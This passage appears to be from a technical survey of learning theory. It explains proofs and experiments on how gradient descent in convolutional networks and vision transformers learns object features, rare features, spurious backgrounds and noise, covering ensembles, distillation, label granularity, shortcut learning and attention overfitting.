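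Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, note that most proofs about training still cover networks of at most two or three layers. They prove that gradient-based training can teach a deep convolutional network a family of tasks in which simple patterns combine into larger ones, level by level. Training one layer at a time is enough, provided that each intermediate layer gets a clean signal from the labels and that the features it needs are at least weakly identifiable. Their data come from a hierarchical grammar and don't contain objects set against background clutter. Mislabelled pictures and pictures of a faint object in front of a strong background also fail to provide the clean signal that the proof requires.

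## Proofs for rare object features and for backgrounds that predict the label

In the two-patch model each class has one object feature, so a network that fails to learn it can only memorize noise. But a photograph of a car can show wheels, headlights and windows, any of which may be enough to identify the car, and the background is usually a road. When several features fit the label, gradient descent tends to learn one of them first, which then slows the learning of the others.

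### Why an early feature holds back the others

The slowdown comes from the factor $|\ell'_i|$ in the training step, which all the patches of a picture share. It equals $1/(1+e^{z_i})$ with $z_i = y_i f(x_i)$, so it starts near 0.5. If some filters learn to detect wheels and raise $z_i$ to 5 on every picture with visible wheels, the factor on those pictures drops to about 0.007. The headlight patches in those pictures then contribute about 75 times less to the filter updates than at the start.

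Headlights still predict the label as well as before, but only pictures with headlights and no wheels still train the network to detect headlights at full strength. Whether the network learns headlights depends on how many such pictures there are and whether it can fit them sooner by memorizing their backgrounds.

### Several views of one object

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, turned this into a theorem. They call the alternative features of a class its views. Their introductory example has two classes and four features, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ belonging to class 1 and $v_3$ and $v_4$ to class 2. In 80% of the pictures, both features of the correct class appear at full strength. In another 10%, only the first of the two appears, and in the last 10%, only the second. Every picture also contains one feature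 of the wrong class at a tenth of full strength, as when a car's headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye.

A network trained on these pictures quickly learns one feature per class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$. These features are enough to classify 90% of the pictures, which soon stop contributing to the updates. The remaining 10% show only $v_2$ or $v_4$. There are too few of them for the network to learn the missing features, so it memorizes their noise and reaches 100% training accuracy but 90% test accuracy.

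The formal model has $k$ classes and pictures of $k^2$ patches. Each class has two features, and all $2k$ feature vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. A feature that is present occupies a fixed number of patches of the form

$$x_p = z_p\, v + \sum_{v'} \alpha_{p,v'}\, v' + \xi_p ,$$

where $z_p$ is the strength of the feature $v$, $\xi_p$ is random noise, and the small numbers $\alpha_{p,v'}$ are traces of other features. In a multi-view picture the strengths $z_p$ add up to at least 1 for both features of the class. In a single-view picture, which occurs with probability $\mu$, they do so for only one. Features of other classes also turn up at random, at lower strength.

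Each trace is at most $k^{-1.5}$, but the traces in $k^2$ patches can add up to $\sqrt{k}$, which outweighs a feature of strength 1 in a linear classifier. The network in the proof uses a smoothed ReLU that behaves like $z^4$ for small responses and like $z$ for large ones, so the traces have almost no effect on its output.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent brings the training error to zero while the test error stays between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$, so the network consistently misclassifies about half of the single-view pictures from run to run. The theorem requires "sufficiently large" $k$, which is a demanding condition. In the example parameters, the weaker feature of a single-view picture has strength $k^{-0.01}$, which is still 0.93 for 1,000 classes, so the feature is far from missing. The general version allows a wider range of parameters.

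A rough count that ignores the activation function shows why the network memorizes noise instead of learning the missing feature. With the example parameters, there are about $k^{0.2}$ single-view training pictures per class, and half of them lack the learned feature. For 100 classes, that leaves little more than one picture per class. The squared length of the missing feature, added up over these pictures, is about $k^{0.2}/2$, whereas the noise patches of just one picture have a total squared length of about $k$. This is the same comparison of signal and noise as in the two-patch model, applied only to the few pictures that lack the learned feature.

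Which view the network learns depends on its random starting weights. Under this activation, a filter's response to a view grows faster as it gets larger, so the network first learns the view that drew the strongest response from any filter at the start. The loss then shrinks before the network learns the other view. Allen-Zhu and Li call the set of views learned this way the "lottery winning" set and show that it contains one view for nearly every class. Even when one view is consistently stronger in the data, the network can learn the weaker one in some runs.

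Networks that differ only in their starting weights should therefore complement each other. In the model, an ensemble, which averages the outputs of a modest number of such networks, has a test error of at most $0.001\mu$, because together the networks have learned every view.

A single new network can also reach the same error if it learns to match the ensemble's outputs, which is called knowledge distillation. For a class-1 picture with a faint trace of $v_4$, the ensemble's scores for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, whereas a network that has learned only $v_3$ gives 2 to 0. To match the 0.1 on every picture, the new network must learn both $v_3$ and $v_4$. The ensemble's scores therefore still produce a gradient for the missing view after the network classifies all its training pictures correctly and the ordinary labels no longer produce one.

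In self-distillation, the teacher is one earlier network of the same design. The probability that student and teacher both miss a given view is about one quarter, so the theorem bounds the error at $0.26\mu$.

### What the experiments on photographs show

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of each of several networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. The table shows CIFAR-100 test accuracy for two versions of ResNet, a standard deep convolutional network, and for a ResNet in the kernel regime.

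| | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-10 | Kernel version of ResNet-10-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.66% | 81.51% | 31.90% (best of ten) |
| Average of ten | 76.85% | 84.69% | 38.32% |
| Several networks trained jointly as a sum | 68.88% | 81.83% (four networks) | 41.47% |
| One network distilled from the ten | 73.74% | 83.81% | 31.38% |
| One network distilled from one other | 73.14% | 83.56% | 27.64% |

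The ten ResNet-34s all fit the training set, and their test accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.43 points, so the five-point gain from averaging did not come from compensating for bad runs. Training ten networks jointly did not help, which is evidence that size alone does not explain the gain. For the kernel networks, by contrast, joint training was better than averaging and distillation gave no improvement, as one would expect if averaging only provided a larger set of fixed features than a single network could reproduce. Averaging did not help when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the photographs with synthetic Gaussian inputs, which have no views.

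To test for views more directly, they took the 32 channels (maps of filter responses) output by the first block of a trained ResNet-28-2 and trained new upper layers on only four channels at a time. The accuracy of single networks dropped from 76.09% to 70.84%, but averaging eight such networks reduced the drop, from 80.33% to 78.75%. Much of the information about the label is therefore redundant across channels. Each channel covers the whole picture, however, so the experiment doesn't establish that the views are different parts of the object. Heat maps of ten ResNet-34s on pictures of cars are better evidence, since the networks responded to different parts of the car, although these are a few examples judged by eye.

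An average of ten distilled ResNet-34s scored 75.60%, two percentage points above a single one, so the distilled networks evidently still differed in what they had learned, and a single one missed some of it.

### Repeated self-distillation as a test

If, as the multi-view account holds, a student learns its teacher's views plus some of its own, a second student trained on the first should learn still more. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, tested this for three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks, with and without heavy data augmentation, and with three weightings of the teacher's outputs. The first round improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 settings, but after that accuracy mostly fluctuated. In one ResNet-18 setting, it went from 95.57% to 95.80%, 95.58% and 95.62% over the three rounds. Accuracy rose in every round in only two settings, both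 ResNet-18 with augmentation. Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view account may not fully explain why self-distillation works.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because the theory also predicts shrinking gains. If each student has an even chance of picking up a view that its teacher lacks, the share of missing views halves every round. After a first gain of 0.23 points, the next two should be about 0.12 and 0.06, both smaller than the largest standard deviation over three runs, 0.17. Allen-Zhu and Li had noted that repeated rounds add very little. But the theory doesn't predict the drops in the second round, which erased the whole first gain in several settings.

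Pham and colleagues propose another explanation, that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Their measurements fit this on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%), but its minimum was slightly sharper by both of their measures. Neither account explains all the results. The objection concerns only self-distillation and leaves the central claim, that a single network learns some views and memorizes the rest, largely untested.

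### Why coarse labels leave rare features unlearned

The multi-view model treats the two features of a class as equally common, but many object features are rarer. All cats share some visual features, and each breed has others of its own. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to the breed features when the labels are only "cat" or "dog".

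Their model has two superclasses, each divided into many subclasses. In an ordinary picture, which they call easy, some patches have the feature common to its superclass, a similar number have the feature of its subclass, and the rest are noise. A hard picture lacks the common feature and contains faint patches of the other superclass's feature and one patch of especially strong noise. They train a two-layer convolutional ReLU network on easy pictures only, with a fresh batch at every step.

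A network trained with superclass labels learns to classify new easy pictures almost perfectly, but its error on hard pictures stays above a constant for any polynomial number of training steps. If the network is trained on the same pictures with subclass labels and predicts the superclass of its highest-scoring subclass, its error becomes small on both easy and hard pictures.

If there are 50 breeds of cat, every cat picture pushes the filters toward the common cat feature, but only one picture in 50 pushes them toward any given breed feature. By the time the network fits the pictures using the common feature, the breed features have barely grown, and the loss is small on every picture because they all contain the common feature. With breed labels, the common feature raises the scores of all 50 breeds alike and so doesn't distinguish them. The loss therefore stays high until the network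 learns the breed features, each of which is as frequent within its own class as the common feature.

Every picture in this training set has the common feature, which exaggerates the effect, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that a few hard training pictures would not necessarily help, because a network may overfit them before it learns the rare features. This happens to the single-view pictures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem.

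The experimental evidence is consistent with the proof, though it measures accuracy, not features. Hong and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many pictures as the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, and then fine-tuned it on the 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 82.51% when the first stage used all 21,843 labels, 77.53% when those labels were merged into 519 broader ones, and 72.75% when they were merged into 38. Training on the 1,000-class ImageNet alone gave 77.91%, so the extra pictures brought no benefit with coarse labels.

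Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs, using labels of varying fineness, and then tested it on 11 broad groups of organisms. The error fell and then rose as the labels became finer. Arbitrary classes did worse than any other labeling scheme. If every picture has its own label, the network can tell classes apart only by irrelevant details.

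Training with fine labels strengthens a classifier's response to whatever distinguishes the subclasses, even if it isn't part of the animal. If one species of gull appears only in pictures of cliffs, the classifier can learn to identify that species by the cliffs.

### When the background is the easier feature

The definition of a view does not require it to belong to the object, so grass that appears in most pictures of cows would qualify. Predictive backgrounds, unlike wheels and headlights, are often easier to learn than the object, so the starting weights no longer determine which feature the network learns first.

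*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, early in training, the filters of a two-layer convolutional network come to respond strongly to the background feature while their response to the object feature stays near its random starting size. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) divides how much each feature varies between pictures by the feature's strength, which gives a ratio $R_s$ for the background and $R_c$ for the object. It proves that after the early phase, the object's share of the output is at most proportional to $R_s/R_c$, even if the object predicts the label better. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows differ in pose, colour and size, so grass would probably have the lower ratio.

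Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out how far a learned background reduces the gradient for the object. Let the background agree with the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the pictures and disagree in a share $\lambda$. A network that uses only the background, and uses it as well as possible, assigns probability $1-\lambda$ to the correct label in the majority and $\lambda$ in the minority. The factor $|\ell'|$ is then $\lambda$ on majority pictures and $1-\lambda$ on minority pictures, and its average is

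$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\lambda + \lambda\cdot(1-\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

The average was $1/2$ at the start of training, so the gradient for the object feature has shrunk to a fraction $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of its original value. This fraction is 19% if 5% of cows stand somewhere other than on grass, and 2% if only 0.5% do. Background and label are usually not perfectly correlated, and the object feature remains learnable only because of the examples where they disagree.

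The simpler the background feature, the sooner this reduction begins and the more slowly the network learns the object. Qiu and colleagues derived this result for networks trained one layer at a time, which is not how people train them in practice.

### Stochastic gradient descent on a linear shortcut and an XOR signal

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze both layers of a ReLU network throughout ordinary training with random batches, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD). To make this possible, they use very simple data. An example is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, with no patches. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, so it is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they agree. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, $x_3$, is the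 shortcut and equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$. The remaining numbers are noise.

The shortcut is linear, since a network can read it directly from the input, while the signal is quadratic, since it requires the product of two numbers. One can think of $x_3$ as the presence or absence of grass, and of the XOR as an animal recognisable only from a combination of details.

The proof splits the weights $w$ of each neuron into a part $w_{\text{sp}}$ along the shortcut, a part $w_{\text{sig}}$ along the direction that helps with XOR, and remaining parts, in the same spirit as the split into object and noise parts for convolutional filters. Initially every weight vector has length $\theta$, spread over all $d$ directions, so each part starts at about $\theta/\sqrt{d}$. In the early stage, the changes per step are of order

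$$\Delta |w_{\text{sp}}| \approx \eta\,(|w_{\text{sp}}| + \theta), \qquad \Delta \|w_{\text{sig}}\| \lesssim \eta\,\|w_{\text{sig}}\| + \eta\,\theta\,\frac{\log^C d}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $C$ a constant. Both parts can grow exponentially, and at similar rates. The shortcut gets ahead because of the additive term, which is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

That factor comes from the shape of the ReLU. A ReLU neuron is linear away from the point where it switches on, and no linear function carries information about XOR. Only examples that put the neuron close to that point push it toward the signal. At the start of training, these are about a $1/\sqrt d$ fraction of examples, whereas every example pushes the neuron toward the shortcut.

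Training then goes through the following stages.

| Stage | Number of steps, up to constants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d/d}\;/\;\eta$ | In each neuron, the shortcut weight takes on the sign of the output weight |
| Ib | $\log\log d\;/\;\eta$ | The shortcut weight grows exponentially, and by the end the network's answer is simply $x_3$ on almost all inputs |
| II | $\big(\log d/\log\log d + \log(1/\theta)\big)/\eta$ | The shortcut grows more and more slowly, and the signal stays suppressed |

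The first two stages are brief, and stage II takes most of the training time. In stage II the network already classifies the majority examples with a growing margin $\bar\gamma$, and their loss gradient falls like $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, the same shrinking factor as before. The input $x_3$ also switches any neuron with a large shortcut weight firmly on or off, so hardly any examples remain near the neuron's switching point and it can no longer learn the XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that both effects are exponentially strong in the square of the shortcut weight.

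At the end of training, accuracy is at least $1-d^{-C}$ on majority examples and at most $d^{-C}$ on minority examples. The number of steps is about what suffices to learn the XOR when no shortcut is present, so the shortcut, besides being learned first, delays the XOR past the point at which the network would otherwise have learned it. This proves the slowdown described by Qiu and colleagues, but only for one pair of features. It doesn't show how the delay changes as the shortcut becomes gradually harder.

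The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority share must approach zero as the dimension grows. Photos of cows on beaches, Beery and colleagues' example, are rare in photo collections, but probably not rare enough to meet this condition.

### When the exceptions are common enough

For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation. The shortcut weight in stage II changes in proportion to $1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)$, where $\psi(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the margin into a probability. Growth therefore stops when the network's confidence equals the reliability of the shortcut, at a margin of $\gamma^\star=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. The minority examples then go on pushing toward the signal. In an idealized single neuron, the signal weight grows exponentially at the rate $R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^\star$,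 in which the average loss factor from the calculation by Qiu and colleagues reappears, and it overtakes the shortcut after a time

$$\tau^\star = \frac{1}{R}\,\log\frac{\sqrt{\gamma^\star}}{\|w_{\text{sig}}(0)\|},$$

measured in units of $1/\eta$ steps. With a starting signal weight of 0.001, the formula gives about 18 units when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 84 when 1% are, and 570 when 0.1% are. Whether a network has "learned the object" can thus depend on when training stops.

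The simulations, with 100 dimensions and ten neurons, show the same reversal when $\lambda$ is large enough. In one run, the shortcut weights rose, then fell, and several neurons switched to the signal around step 500. The neurons ended up in two separate groups, one for each feature, and the network still responded to the shortcut after learning the signal. This separation is one reason retraining only the last layer can make a network rely less on the background.

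With constant $\lambda$, the network learns the shortcut and the signal at the same time for much of training. In stage Ib the signal is already growing without suppression, at a similar relative rate to the shortcut, but it starts from a smaller value. The timing matters for methods that stop a first network early and treat its mistakes as the minority examples. If they stop before the end of stage Ib, the mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut, and if they stop late, the network may have begun to learn the signal.

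### The same conclusion in the kernel regime

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, reach a similar result with a much shorter argument. In the kernel regime, a fixed function called the kernel, $K(x_j,x_i)$, describes how training on picture $i$ affects the output for picture $j$. They assume that the kernel is the sum of an object part, $\beta^c y_jy_i$, and a background part, $\beta^s a_ja_i$, where $y$ is the label, $a=\pm1$ is the type of background, and $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ are the strengths of the object and background features.

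At the start, each picture pushes with the same force of $1/2$. Averaging over the training set, the object part of the output grows at the rate $\beta^c/2$ toward the true label. The background part grows at the rate

$$\frac{\beta^s}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_iy_i = \frac{\beta^s(2\alpha-1)}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of pictures whose background agrees with the label. The background is ahead if $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$. With 95% agreement, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the object, and with 60% agreement, five times. Under this condition, for some time after the start, the expected output is right on majority pictures and wrong on minority ones, however clearly the object shows.

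Since $\alpha=1-\lambda$, the factor $(2\alpha-1)/2$ equals $\tfrac12-\lambda$, which also controls the early growth of the shortcut in the XOR proof.

Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For land birds on land, the network's average outputs for the background alone settled much faster than those for the bird alone. To apply the theory, they trained one network to fit the background and a second to fit what the first had missed, then used the losses of both to pick 10% of the training pictures. Ordinary training on this selection raised accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy from 81.15% to 91.91%. The gain suggests that the losses separate the two features in a deep network, but it can't confirm the kernel calculation.

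The kernel argument leaves out most of what makes the question interesting. Fazla and Hashemi take the strengths $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ as inputs, so they assume the shortcut's advantage, which in the XOR model follows from the difference between a linear and a quadratic feature. They also assume that separate weights process the object and the background, so a neuron can't start with one and turn to the other, and the suppression through the switching point can't occur. The theorem covers only an initial period of training, whose length is unspecified.

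The kernel regime also cannot show how a filter comes to respond to grass. Hong and colleagues avoided it because a network whose features hardly change in a first round of training has nothing new to carry over to a second task. The kernel networks in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment showed the same limitation when they gained nothing from distillation.

### Batch size

The random choice of pictures at each training step may favour one feature over another. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats each training picture as a player in a game and assumes that the network contains subnetworks specialised for different features. Under that assumption, gradient descent on the full training set favours shortcuts, while SGD on small batches favours strictly correct features.

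This seems to contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which SGD learns the shortcut, but both results could be true because the theorem is for large batches. It requires more than $d\log^6(d)/\theta^2$ examples per step, and their simulations used 5,000 examples for 100 dimensions. Batches of that size average out most of the randomness, so SGD behaves much like gradient descent on the full data. A proof for small batches that follows the features step by step, as the XOR proof does, would show whether the noise helps the network learn the object.

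## Proofs for attention in vision transformers

The convolutional networks in these proofs weight all patches equally. A transformer also learns how much attention to give each patch. Gradient descent changes the attention and the value weights at the same time, and how far each has progressed affects how fast the other changes.

### The feedback loop

Take a single token that collects information from several patches. Let the number $v_j$ be the amount by which patch $j$ pushes the output toward the correct class, and let $s_j$ be its score, the number that goes into the softmax. With $a_j$ for the resulting attention weight, the output is $f = \sum_j a_j v_j$, and small changes in the scores and values affect it at the rates

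$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - f), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_j} = a_j .$$

Training therefore raises a patch's score if the patch's value is above the current average $f$ and lowers the score if the value is below. Training also changes the value, in proportion to the attention on the patch.

Suppose there are four patches, each with an attention weight of 0.25, and the object patch has value 1 while the three background patches have value 0. The output is 0.25. Its gradient is $0.25 \times (1-0.25) = +0.1875$ on the object patch's score and $0.25\times(0-0.25) = -0.0625$ on each background patch's score. These four gradients sum to zero because softmax weights always sum to 1. If the scores start at 0, a step of size 4 moves them to 0.75 and −0.25, which raises the attention on the object patch to about 0.475. The gradient on each patch's value equals its attention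 weight, so in the next step it is about 0.475 for the object patch and 0.175 for each background patch, compared with 0.25 for all four before.

In this example the gradient on the object's score equals $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the attention on the object. The gradient peaks at $a=0.5$ and falls to 0.0099 at $a=0.99$, so attention changes very little once it is concentrated on one patch.

These formulas don't distinguish the object from noise, so if a noise patch had the value 1, attention would move to the noise. If all the values were equal, the gradients on the scores would all be zero and attention would stay where it was. The outcome depends on which patch's value becomes larger early in training, so the comparison of growth rates from the convolutional proofs matters here too.

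### The race between object and noise, with attention

In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed this loop from small random weights to the end of training. Each of their images has $M$ patches. One is the object patch, which equals $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the class, and these two vectors are orthogonal and have equal length. The other patches are random noise, and one of them is stronger than the rest by a factor of $5\sqrt M$. Every patch collects from all the patches through one attention layer, and the network averages the results instead of using a CLS token. The query, key and value matrices are trained by gradient descent on the full training set of $N$ images.

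The proof divides training into three stages. In the first, the attention weights are nearly equal and the values are tiny random numbers, so the loop could favor either object or noise patches. As in the convolutional case, the object's value grows faster because many pictures contribute to its growth, while only one contributes to that of any given noise patch. The stage ends when the object's value is at least $3M$ times as large as that of any noise patch. From then on, the attention on the object patches of the training pictures can only rise.

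In the second stage, the network's outputs are still close to zero, so every picture pushes with about the same force. The object's value grows linearly with time $t$. The gap $g$ between the object's score and a noise patch's score grows much more slowly, because the factor $a(1-a)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-g}$ as attention concentrates. The gap then follows $dg/dt = c\,t\,e^{-g}$, which gives

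$$g(t) = \log\!\big(e^{g(0)} + \tfrac{c}{2}\,t^2\big).$$

The attention on the noise patches therefore falls only as $1/t^2$, but it is still close to zero by the end of the stage. In the third stage, the object's value grows logarithmically while the training loss falls to a chosen target $\epsilon$, which takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

The result depends on $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. If this product is above some constant, the test loss is close to zero by the time the training loss reaches $\epsilon$. If it is below another constant, the training loss still reaches $\epsilon$ but the test loss stays high, because both value and attention come to favor the noise patches.

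Jiang and colleagues see an advantage for transformers here, since the first convolutional threshold was $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ with $q$ above 2. At an SNR of 1/4, their threshold requires a constant times 16 training pictures, compared with a constant times 64 for a convolutional network with $q=3$. This advantage may not come from attention, however, because the convolutional exponent is above 2 only as a result of that network raising its responses to a power, which the transformer's value weights do not do. The plain ReLU networks analysed by Kou and colleagues can classify new pictures at still lower signal-to-noise ratios when the patches have many dimensions, although that result concerns the error rate and not the test loss.

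The conditions are as far from practice as those for convolutional networks. With 20 images, a target loss of 0.01 and an SNR of 1, the proof requires queries and keys with about 4 million entries and patches with about $1.6\times10^{13}$, even ignoring logarithmic factors. The accompanying experiment used 512 and 1,024 entries, respectively.

### What the heatmap tests

In that experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained the network on artificial pictures with 16 patches, varying the number of training pictures from 2 to 20 and the SNR from 0.16 to 15.6. They stopped each run at a training loss of 0.01 and measured the loss on 100 new pictures. In a heatmap of the results, the curve $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2 = 1000$ nearly follows the border between low and high test loss.

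The experiment agrees with the theory, but it is not a very strict test. The theory predicts the shape of the curve but not the constant 1000. In the experiment, the curve runs only from about 4 pictures at an SNR of 15.6 to 20 pictures at an SNR of 7.1. A cubic rule through the same starting point would reach 20 pictures at an SNR of about 9, so the heatmap cannot distinguish a square rule from a cubic one very sharply.

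The constant is large because the SNR in the formula compares the object with the ordinary noise patches, while the object's main competitor is the loud patch, which is 20 times stronger than those patches in this experiment. Measured against the loud patch, the border lies at $1000/20^2 = 2.5$, which is of order 1, as it should be.

Two more runs with four patches fit the same interpretation. With 16 pictures and an object vector of length 25, the product measured against the loud patch is about 4.9, and the object's score and value both grew faster than the loud patch's. With 10 pictures and a length of 15, the product is about 1.1, and the loud patch's score and value both grew faster. The proof's guarantee is very loose by comparison, because its formula for the length of the first stage gives a positive number only if $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ exceeds $1500M^3$, which is about 6 million for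 16 patches.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the main restriction of their theory is its reliance on one noise patch being much stronger than the others. A cluttered photograph may have dozens of equally strong background patches. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) tracks queries and keys in the same way for networks trained on deliberately perturbed images.

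### New pictures and wrong labels

The proof that attention on the object rises applies to the training pictures. On a new picture, the score between an unfamiliar noise patch's query and the object's key averages to zero, so, as Jiang and colleagues point out, attention on the object may be lower than on the training pictures. The network still classifies new pictures correctly because the value weights give the object patch a large value and the noise patches small ones, so the output has the right sign even when the object's share of attention is modest. Even in this toy model, a correct prediction can therefore depend on the object without the attention map highlighting it.

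Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, raise another objection. These pictures all have correct labels, so fitting every training picture does not conflict with learning the object. They flip a small share of the labels and train a smaller model with one query vector, which serves as the CLS token, and one value vector, both starting at zero.

Two steps of gradient descent fit every training picture, including the mislabelled ones, while the test error stays close to the share of flipped labels. In the first step only the value vector changes, because the gradients on the scores are zero when all the values are equal. After this step, the object's value agrees with the true label and the value of each training picture's noise agrees with the dataset label, so the two conflict in mislabelled pictures. In the second step the query shifts attention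 toward patches whose values agree with the dataset label, which in a mislabelled picture are the noise patches.

This works if the SNR is at least $c/\sqrt n$ for a sufficiently large $c$, the same scaling as in the theorem of Jiang and colleagues. In the simplest case, with two patches and $c=6$, the theorem guarantees that the network puts more than 97% of its attention on noise in mislabelled pictures. The network thus memorizes wrong labels by diverting attention from the object in those pictures. For correctly labelled pictures, the theorem guarantees only that attention on the object is at least $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of patches. This is the equal share each patch started with, so the theorem does not show that training increases attention on the object.

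The two-step result also needs a step size within 2% of a particular value, and training takes longer with smaller steps. The required SNR scaling doesn't depend on the step size. Magen and colleagues prove the same SNR requirement for the solution with the smallest weights that fits all the training pictures, and show that this solution overfits harmfully if the SNR is lower.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024) study much longer training in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*. They fix the value weights in advance to point in roughly the right direction, and train only a CLS-like query and the matrix that compares it with the patches. Some background patches contain a faint trace of a class, and one contains a faint trace of the wrong class, so a network can fit a wrong label by selecting that patch.

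When $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is large, the network attends to the object in every training picture and ignores the wrong labels. When it is small, the network first fits all the labels, right and wrong, and learns to select the object in new pictures only much later. The object's score rises in proportion to $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2\cdot\log\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps in suitable units, so $\tau$ has to be of order $e^{1/(n\cdot\text{SNR}^2)}$ for the score to become large enough. This is about 7 when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is 0.5, about 22,000 when it is 0.1, and nearly 500 million when it is 0.05.

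This result is compatible with the harmful overfitting that Jiang and colleagues prove for a small $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$, because the two theorems cover different networks at different points in training. Jiang and colleagues measure the test loss when the training loss reaches its target, and their network also learns the values, so it can memorize noise in them too. Sakamoto and Sato start with useful values and continue training long after the network fits the training set. They also assume that the SNR is not too low for the dimension, since otherwise chance overlaps between noise patches overwhelm the object.

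Their simulations used 20 pictures with eight patches each and 20% wrong labels.

| | Strong noise | Balanced | Strong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch dimension | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Length of the object vector | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ | 0.1 | 4 | 200 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Test accuracy | 87% | 100% | 100% |

The training accuracy of 80% in the last column is what a network gets if it ignores all the wrong labels. In the first column, the network sometimes selected pure noise patches, and its accuracy on new pictures was lower.

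Sakamoto and Sato also retrained only the last attention layer of a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of them mislabelled. The training loss rose from 0.00 with 20 pictures to 0.12 with 1,000, while test accuracy stayed at 95% to 96%. This rise matches the theory, in which wrong labels are harder to fit when there are more pictures. But even with 1,000 pictures the network memorized many of the wrong labels, since a classifier that ignored them could not reach a training loss below about 0.3.

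### A majority vote among patches

A real object usually covers many patches, and a picture of one class can contain patches that resemble another. *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models both. Each patch is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. Two of the patterns correspond to the two classes, the others are irrelevant to the label, and the label is the class whose pattern appears in more patches. Let $\alpha$ be the average fraction of patches that have the correct class's pattern. The network has one attention layer followed by a small ReLU network and is trained with stochastic gradient descent.

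As training proceeds, each patch's total attention to the patches that vote for the correct label rises to nearly 1, and the remainder shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The query and key vectors of these patches grow longer while those of irrelevant patterns hardly change, so the inner products between the longer vectors come to dominate the softmax. "Relevant" in this model means relevant to the label, so if grass determined the label, the same proof would show attention concentrating on grass.

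When the noise and initial errors are small, the number of training images sufficient for error-free classification grows like $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of patches that show the object. Li and colleagues also analyse the same network with its queries and keys frozen at their starting values, and their bound then grows like $1/\alpha^4$. If the object shrinks from half the patches to a quarter, the first bound rises fourfold and the second sixteenfold.

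Both bounds give a number of training pictures that is sufficient but may not be necessary. A network with frozen attention might succeed with far fewer, so the gap between the bounds does not prove that training the attention helps. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the comparison fair because they derived both bounds with the same technique.

Their simulations help to fill the gap. They ran 20 trials for each combination of $\alpha$ and training-set size and counted a trial as a success if the test loss fell below 0.001. The number of pictures needed was almost linear in $1/\alpha^2$ with trained attention and in $1/\alpha^4$ with frozen attention, though the two networks differed by only 1% in the number of trainable weights. However, in the test of the $1/\alpha^2$ rule, half of all patches were irrelevant, so $\alpha$ could vary only between a quarter and a half. Any patch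 that stopped voting for the correct class also became a vote for the wrong one, so some of the extra pictures may have been needed because the vote was closer rather than because the object was smaller.

Another simulation tracked attention directly, using 200 pictures of 50 patches each, with $\alpha=0.5$ and 5% of patches voting for the wrong class. The total attention on patches voting for the correct class rose to nearly 1, and the rest fell to nearly 0. In a similar setting, removing irrelevant or very noisy patches lowered the test loss, but removing patches at random did not help. Removing background patches also improved test accuracy on small photographs pasted onto pictures of plants.

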